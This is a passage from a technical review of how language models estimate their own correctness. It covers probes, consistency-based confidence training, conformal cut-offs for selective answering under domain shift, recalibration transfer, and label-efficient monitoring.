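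The arithmetic result fits the explanation less well. All the held-out arithmetic questions belong to one topic, so a prediction based only on the model's average accuracy on that topic would give every question the same score. A correlation of 0.99 requires information about individual questions. Some of that information could come from the length of the numbers. The trained copy may also have learned to work out the answers. It receives the options and trains on 108,000 sums, and its training target, the probability of the correct option, indirectly reveals which option is correct. If the copy can identify that option, it can detect that the original model prefers another, which would reflect better arithmetic rather than better self-knowledge. Checking whether the copy's activations reveal the correct option would help to distinguish better arithmetic from self-knowledge, but Yax and colleagues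 don't report such a test.

They did test whether a probe on the final layer picks up consistency only because that layer is about to produce the answer probabilities. They retrained every model with the probe halfway through the network. On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence still followed consistency (0.88) more closely than accuracy (0.76), so the signal doesn't depend on the last layers. On arithmetic, the correlation with accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.86, about the same as with consistency. The correlation between distance and which signal dominated fell to 0.07. What the models had learned about their accuracy in arithmetic therefore depended on the later layers, as one would expect if the models were working out the answers.

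### When the model's judgement and the truth disagree

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, ran a related test on ordinary probes. Four models answered maths questions and questions about film actors, then said whether they thought each answer was right. Lu looked at the cases where the model confidently rejected a right answer or confidently accepted a wrong one, since a probe cannot match both the truth and the model's judgement there.

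Lu built one direction in the activations from the model's judgements and another from actual correctness, then tested how well each transferred between maths and films. The judgement direction ranked answers the model accepted above those it rejected in all eight transfers, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction had AUROCs from 0.17 to 0.44, so it usually ranked wrong answers above right ones. Even a simple probe trained only on right and wrong labels followed the model's judgement in all eight transfers.

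These results agree with Yax and colleagues that signals of a model's own view of its answers transfer better than signals of whether the answers are correct. They are weaker evidence about repeated errors, because Lu kept only questions that a model got right at least once and wrong at least once in eight tries. They also don't show that the correctness direction works close to the training data, since it scored below 0.5 in seven of eight tests within a single subject.

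It is also unclear how much of the transferable signal is specific to each model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted each model's correctness from its own activations and from those of other models reading the same question. Across all questions, the other models' activations usually worked about as well, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for maths. This matches the small difference between models A and B in 2022. A confidence score that seems to measure a model's own uncertainty may therefore largely reflect how hard the question is for models in general. Researchers could test how much by training one model to predict another's accuracy and checking whether its confidence follows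 its own consistency or the other model's.

### Training on consistency directly

Some methods derive the training target from the consistency of a model's answers. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) sampled several answers to each question and found the share that agreed with the most common one. They converted this share into the typical accuracy on questions with similar agreement, and trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state that figure. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and its ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04. Confidence estimates also improved, though by less, on medical and legal questions that were not part of training.

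Confidence based on consistency can transfer in larger models too, and in a form that users can read. But like other methods that train on agreement, this one can't train the model to give low confidence to an error it repeats.

The improvement was also specific to the format used in training. Models trained to state a percentage did not reliably get better at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly, and training on that choice did not reliably improve the percentages. If training on one task had taught the models to use a single internal signal, both tasks should have improved. Training on both tasks together gave broader gains.

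### Larger models and written reasoning

The experiments by Yax and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, which the models answered without written reasoning. The models were fairly small and quantised, with each weight stored at a reduced precision of 4 bits to save memory. Open questions have no fixed list of options, so measuring consistency on them would require repeated sampling, as semantic entropy does.

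*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) provides some evidence from larger models, though it involved no confidence training. Models answered a question and stated their confidence. Later, they chose between showing the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". In four models working without written reasoning, including GPT-4o, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. For token probability, the median difference was only 0.02. Four reasoning models also showed the pattern for stated confidence.

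This is only indirect support for the idea that confidence follows something other than truth, because willingness to answer isn't the same as consistency. The results also count in favour of consistency as a training signal, because token probabilities, from which consistency is calculated, separated right answers from wrong ones better than the verbal ratings did (AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65).

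A model's accuracy is harder to predict before it answers when the answer requires written reasoning. In Cencerrado and colleagues' tests, the trivia probe scored 0.78 to 0.86 on simple sums but only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K, whose problems take several steps. They conclude that the activations represent correctness differently in factual recall and arithmetic, but the good scores on simple sums suggest that the number of steps matters more than the subject. A model may have settled on the answer to "What is 5 plus 2?" by the end of the question. The answer to a longer problem depends on steps the model hasn't written yet, so its activations may not yet contain concentrated answer probabilities for a probe to read.

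## Carrying a cut-off score to a new domain

Using a detector requires a cut-off score. The system gives the answers that score above it and, for the rest, abstains or passes the question to a person or a larger model. Researchers call this selective answering. With a stricter cut-off, the system lets through fewer mistakes but answers fewer questions, so people usually set a limit on errors, such as 10% of accepted answers, and look for the most permissive cut-off that stays within that limit.

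### Choosing a cut-off on source data

The obvious method is to mark some source answers and find the cut-off at which 10% of the accepted ones are wrong. But a sample with 10% errors could easily come from a true rate of 15%. A safer method uses the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest true error rate that could still plausibly produce so few errors. For $k$ errors among $n$ accepted answers, the 95% bound $U$ solves

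$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,U^{i}(1-U)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

A cut-off passes if $U$, the upper bound on its error rate, is at most 10%. With 100 accepted answers, it passes with at most four errors. With no errors, $U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, where $n$ is the number of accepted answers, so it needs at least 29 to pass. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a similar rule, which selects the most permissive cut-off whose upper bound meets the limit.

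In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) applied the Clopper–Pearson rule to three small open models, using the probability of the chosen option as the score. They randomly split the questions in ARC-Challenge, the school science test, into one half for setting the cut-off and one half for testing it. Qwen3-4B answered 85% of the test questions with an average error of 7.0%. Llama-3.1-8B answered 70% and Gemma-3-4B only 29%.

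The error rate still exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of the random splits, about twice the guaranteed 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small number of labelled questions, about 586. The selection rule probably contributes too, because it tries 100 cut-offs on the same answers and keeps the loosest that passes, which may have passed by luck. The small test halves probably also contribute, because a cut-off with a true error rate below 10% can exceed that limit on them by chance.

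### How conformal risk control gives a guarantee

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, get their guarantee from a counting argument. Suppose we have 999 marked source answers and one new answer, and want at most a 5% chance that the new answer is both accepted and wrong. We choose the loosest cut-off at which

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le 0.05$$

where $k$ is the number of source answers that are accepted and wrong. With $n = 999$, $k$ can be at most 49. The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the new answer is also accepted and wrong, so at most 50 of the 1,000 answers can be. If the new answer is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, its chance of being one of those 50 is at most 5%.

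That last step needs the source and target data to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the answers together would not change their joint distribution. Random halves of one dataset satisfy this. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) set cut-offs on one half of a dataset to give a chosen abstention rate. On the other half, the actual rate came within 1.2 percentage points of the chosen one, on average. This tests how often the system abstains, not how often it is wrong.

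The argument fails in a new domain. In the earlier example of a silent failure, answers labelled "high" were 94% accurate on the source but only 50% accurate on the target. Accepting every "high" answer gives 40 accepted errors per 1,000 questions on the source, which is within a 5% limit, but 160 per 1,000 on the target. More source data would not help, because a target answer does not have the same chance of being an error as the source answers.

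This version of the guarantee also limits the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, not the error rate among accepted answers. If the system accepts half the questions, wrong answers to 5% of all questions make up 10% of the accepted answers. The counting argument doesn't directly cover the error rate among accepted answers, because that rate can rise when the cut-off gets stricter. For example, if one of ten accepted answers is wrong and a stricter cut-off removes five right ones, the error rate rises from 10% to 20%.

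Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the guarantee to such cases, with an allowance for how far the cut-off moves when one answer leaves the data. For selective answering with an error limit $\alpha$, the allowance is

$$\beta = \frac{2\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}$$

where $K$ is the largest number of places the cut-off moves in the ranking of answers. With a 10% limit, 999 labelled answers and an average $K$ of 5, $\beta$ is 0.009. If the system accepts half the questions, the error rate among them can then exceed 10% by up to 1.8 points. This guarantee needs exchangeable data too, as does the Clopper–Pearson rule, which Salem and colleagues also call conformal risk control.

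### Four ways to set a cut-off for new questions

Salem and colleagues tested what happens when the data are not exchangeable. They took MMLU-Pro, the harder multiple-choice test, as the source and ARC-Challenge as the target, again with a 10% error limit. They set the cut-off in four ways: on source answers only, on source answers reweighted to resemble the target, on target answers only, and on source and target answers pooled. This is the share of ARC questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered:

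| Cut-off set on | No target labels | 25 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| Reweighted source | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Target only | 0% | 0% | 28% | 56% | 70% |
| Source and target pooled | 29% | 33% | 34% | 36% | 42% |

The source cut-off was too strict for the easier target, so the system withheld more than half of the answers it could have given. Salem and colleagues don't report the error rates for these transfers, but the cut-off was probably safe, since Llama could answer about 70% of ARC questions with an error rate under 10%.

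A hundred target labels were more useful than all the source data. With 25 labels, the target-only method could not accept any answers, because 25 are too few to pass even if all are correct. Pooling source and target data did better than target labels alone at 25 and 50 labels, although Salem and colleagues write that it never did. But a pooled sample that is mostly source data gives no guarantee for the target domain.

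Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B answered no ARC questions with the source cut-off. Both models got more than 56% of MMLU-Pro questions wrong, and almost no cut-off on that test could meet a 10% limit, so there was no usable cut-off to transfer. This explanation is simpler than the one Salem and colleagues give, which is a larger shift in the scores.

The second pair of datasets was Natural Questions, made of questions typed into a search engine, and TriviaQA. No model accepted any answers under any of the four strategies. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the datasets differing too much in answer style and difficulty. But the target-only method uses no source data, so that difference can't explain why it also failed with 500 TriviaQA labels. Either the models' most confident trivia answers were wrong too often, or the score did not pick out the correct ones, so the result provides little evidence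 about transfer.

### When a breach goes unnoticed

A system that stops answering is useless, but its operators will notice. It is harder to notice a system that keeps answering at a normal-looking rate while its error rate passes the limit. Salem and colleagues produced this failure by changing only the prompt. They set a cut-off on ARC with an ordinary prompt, then kept it for a prompt that asks the model to reason step by step:

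| Model | Answered, ordinary prompt | Error | Answered, reasoning prompt | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87% | 7.3% | 67% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 7.7% | 53% | 4.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 52% | 7.3% | 35% | 4.8% |

Qwen's error rate reached twice the limit while it still answered two thirds of the questions. A new cut-off, set using answers to the reasoning prompt, lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but Qwen then answered 36% of the questions.

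Salem and colleagues say the reasoning prompt made Qwen's probabilities more spread out, so the old cut-off was too permissive. More spread alone would have made the cut-off stricter, because fewer answers would reach it. The accepted answers could only get worse if a given score now meant a lower chance of being right, a change called concept shift.

A cut-off's failure on new questions can be harder to notice if the model's scores don't reflect the change. In another test, the team set a cut-off on easy questions and used it on hard ones. Qwen abstained on every question when "hard" meant that Qwen itself had low confidence. When "hard" meant that a different model had low confidence, Qwen answered some, with an error rate of 23.3%.

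Smaller changes in difficulty cause smaller breaches. When the source had equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions and half the target questions were hard, Qwen went over the limit in 47% of trials. But its average error was 9.9%, so many of these breaches were slight. Setting a separate cut-off for each difficulty level eliminated the breaches for Qwen and Llama. Much of this improvement may come from answering fewer questions. Salem and colleagues compared their full method with a single cut-off, set strictly enough that the model answered the same share of questions, and the two limited errors at each difficulty level about equally well.

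### What a difference in accuracy can certify

A developer can also correct the scores instead of moving the cut-off, so that a score of 0.9 again means a 90% chance of being right. Afrin and Shihab tested whether such corrections transfer for AI judges, which are models that read a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, then estimate the probability that the other model is right. Their full audit covers 13 judges and 1,176 transfers between eight domains. They also examined the common rule of thumb that a correction is safe to reuse if accuracy is similar in both domains.

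A difference in accuracy can sometimes prove that a correction has failed. The average calibration error is at least the gap between accuracy and the mean score, so for a source $s$ and a target $t$

$$\text{CE}_t \ge |\pi_t - \pi_s| - |\mu_t - \mu_s| - |\pi_s - \mu_s|$$

where $\pi$ is accuracy and $\mu$ is the mean corrected score. Suppose both are 80% on the source. If accuracy falls to 50% on the target while the mean score falls only to 70%, the calibration error is at least $30 - 10 - 0 = 20$ points. If the mean score also falls to 50%, the bound is zero, which proves nothing, because high scores could still be going to the wrong answers.

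In practice, the accuracy gap was also a weak predictor of the harm done by Platt scaling, a correction that fits a slope and an offset to the scores. The correlation was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and it was 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers to be judged. Using the same labels to measure both the gap and the harm would have raised the first correlation to 0.44, so a test that reuses labels could make the gap look more useful than it is.

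Afrin and Shihab also turned the bound into a formal test that rejects a correction when the evidence of failure is strong enough. In simulations it caught no bad corrections with up to 256 labels per domain, and only 13% with 1,024. The labels did more good when used for a new correction, as these averages over 448 transfers show:

| Correction | Fitted on | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
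|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | One source domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, reweighted | One source domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | One source domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All domains except the target | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 target answers | −0.171 | 9% |

The best correction lowers the average Brier score from 0.414 for the raw scores to about 0.243, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 achieved by giving every answer a score of 50%. Temperature scaling, which pulls scores towards 50%, mostly helped by making very overconfident judges' scores less extreme.

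A correction can also make decisions worse if the cut-off stays the same, because even a correction that preserves the order of answers can change which ones reach the cut-off. In one test, the system accepted answers scoring at least 0.5 and received a penalty of 0.5 for each abstention. Platt scaling fitted on other domains reduced the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728.

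### When reweighting source data is valid

Reweighting tries to make the source data resemble the target. Each source answer gets a weight equal to how common its kind of input is on the target divided by how common it is on the source. Suppose the source is 80% easy and 20% hard questions and the target is the reverse. Easy answers get a weight of 0.25 and hard ones a weight of 4. If the error rates are 5% and 30%, the source error is 10%, and the weighted estimate is

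$$0.8 \times 0.25 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 4 \times 30\% = 25\%$$

which is the true error on the target. Afrin and Shihab prove that exact weights recover the target error under two conditions. The chance of being right must be the same for the same input in both domains, and every kind of input on the target must also occur in the source. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) uses similar weights to extend guarantees for cut-offs to shifted data.

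In a simulation that met both conditions, reweighting lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, as good as using the true weights. It changed nothing in the real transfers between domains, where the estimated weights were nearly equal. A classifier could also tell source questions from target questions perfectly by their words, and Afrin and Shihab conclude that the domains hardly overlap, at least in their wording. The evidence for this is thin, because a classifier trained on only 40 questions, with many more words than questions, can separate almost any two small sets of texts, and the team did not test it on held-out questions.

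### Recalibration that did transfer

Other studies got better results with more closely related data. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, trained a small network to turn an uncertainty score into a probability of being right. They fitted it on one set of factual questions and used it on two others. These are the ECEs for Ministral-3-8B, averaged over ten uncertainty scores:

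| Correction fitted on | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.271 | 0.331 | 0.353 |
| TriviaQA | **0.096** | 0.133 | 0.260 |
| SciQ | 0.126 | **0.065** | 0.167 |
| PopQA | 0.206 | 0.188 | **0.138** |

Transfer worked best between TriviaQA and SciQ. It was weaker to and from PopQA, whose questions are about obscure people and things. On TriviaQA, the correction borrowed from SciQ lowered ECE more than a correction fitted on 64 TriviaQA labels did, while the correction borrowed from PopQA lowered it less than one fitted on eight labels. A borrowed correction can therefore save labels, but only if it comes from a closely related dataset.

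However, a lower ECE is weak evidence here, because a correction can lower ECE just by pushing every score towards the model's overall accuracy. A correction trained with half of its labels corrupted lowered ECE on TriviaQA by 23 points, compared with 17 for one trained on clean labels. The SciQ correction also lowered the average AUROC on PopQA by 0.06, which is possible because the network doesn't have to preserve the order of the scores.

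Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, transferred Platt scaling between MMLU, TruthfulQA and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test. They used the corrected confidence to rewrite each answer with phrases such as "probably", then had three language models rate how confident the text sounded. On average over five models, every transfer lowered the calibration error. The results with confidence taken from agreement between repeated answers suggest why:

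| Correction fitted on | Overconfidence on that dataset | Drop in error, SQuAD 2.0 | Drop in error, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 18 points | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 33 points | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 33 points | 57% | 45% |

The models were equally overconfident on SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA, and a correction from either dataset worked on the other with little or no loss. The MMLU correction was too small but still helped, because it adjusted confidence in the right direction. Yeh and colleagues conclude that corrections transfer only if both datasets are miscalibrated in the same direction. They did not test a pair that fails this condition, such as one that includes very easy tasks, where models can be underconfident.

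This condition may also explain why Platt scaling did so much worse for the AI judges. Its offset can reflect the source domain's accuracy, and the judges' domains covered very different tasks, with only 24 answers each for fitting. Temperature scaling has no offset, so it transfers less of what is specific to the source. Pooling several sources is another way to avoid overfitting to one. According to *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), Kamath and colleagues took a similar approach in 2020, training an error predictor on examples from both inside and outside the original domain.

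### How many labels a check needs

The most direct check is to mark a random sample of accepted answers from the target. Suppose the cut-off promises 94% accuracy and the true figure is 50%. With 50 labelled answers, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.07$$

The measured accuracy will usually fall between 36% and 64%, well below 94%. Even ten answers would probably be enough. If we flag the cut-off when three or more of the ten are wrong, we catch this failure 95% of the time and wrongly flag a cut-off that really is 94% accurate only 2% of the time.

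A gap of five points is much harder to see. If the true accuracy is 89%, the standard error with 50 answers is 4.4 points, nearly as large as the gap. To detect it 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, we need

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.94 \times 0.06} + 0.842\sqrt{0.89 \times 0.11}}{0.05}\right)^{2} \approx 171$$

labelled answers. The number depends on the promised accuracy as well as on the gap, and telling 45% from 50% would take about 620.

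Only accepted answers count towards the check, so if the system accepts a third of the questions, marking 171 questions at random gives only about 57 useful labels. If the check fails, the same answers can help set a new cut-off, but confirming that the new one works requires fresh labels.

Mistakes in the labels also affect the cut-off. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the source labels at random, the share of ARC questions that Qwen answered fell from 85% to 57%. Most accepted answers are right, so random flips mostly mark right answers as wrong, which makes the cut-off stricter. An automatic marker that is too lenient would make the cut-off looser and hide a breach.

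### Checks without labels

Some checks need only the scores. The simplest is to watch the share of answers that clear the cut-off. Doula (2026), in *Conformal Calibration Transfer*, uses two others on image classifiers. One compares the whole distribution of uncertainty scores in the two domains. The other calculates the effective sample size after reweighting, which shows how many source examples the estimate really depends on:

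$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If one of 100 examples has a weight of 50 and the others each have a weight of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 4, and the reweighted estimate is too unstable to trust.

These checks are good at detecting changes in the inputs, but they can't show whether the answers got worse. For example, when Salem and colleagues switched to the reasoning prompt, the share of accepted answers fell by about 20 points for both Qwen and Llama, but Qwen's error rate nearly tripled while Llama's nearly halved.

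Confidence-based monitoring can miss a failure completely. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that it breaks down under concept shift, because the model may stay confident while it is wrong. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) looks for disagreement instead and offers statistical guarantees that hold only under certain assumptions.

Afrin and Shihab proved a limit for calibration, and Doula proves a similar one for prediction sets, which list enough options to include the right one with a chosen probability. Without labels from the target domain or assumptions about it, a method that guarantees 90% coverage on four-option questions must, in the worst case, list at least 3.6 options on average.

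A few human labels can give a more precise estimate of accuracy when combined with an automatic judge, as in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026). Suppose a judge model marks 88% of 5,000 accepted answers as right. A person checks 100 of them and finds that only 80 of the 88 the judge passed were right, and that all 12 it failed were wrong. Subtracting this 8-point error from the judge's 88% gives an estimate of 80%. Its standard error is just under 3 points, compared with 4 for the 100 human labels alone, and it shrinks as the judge and the person agree more often.
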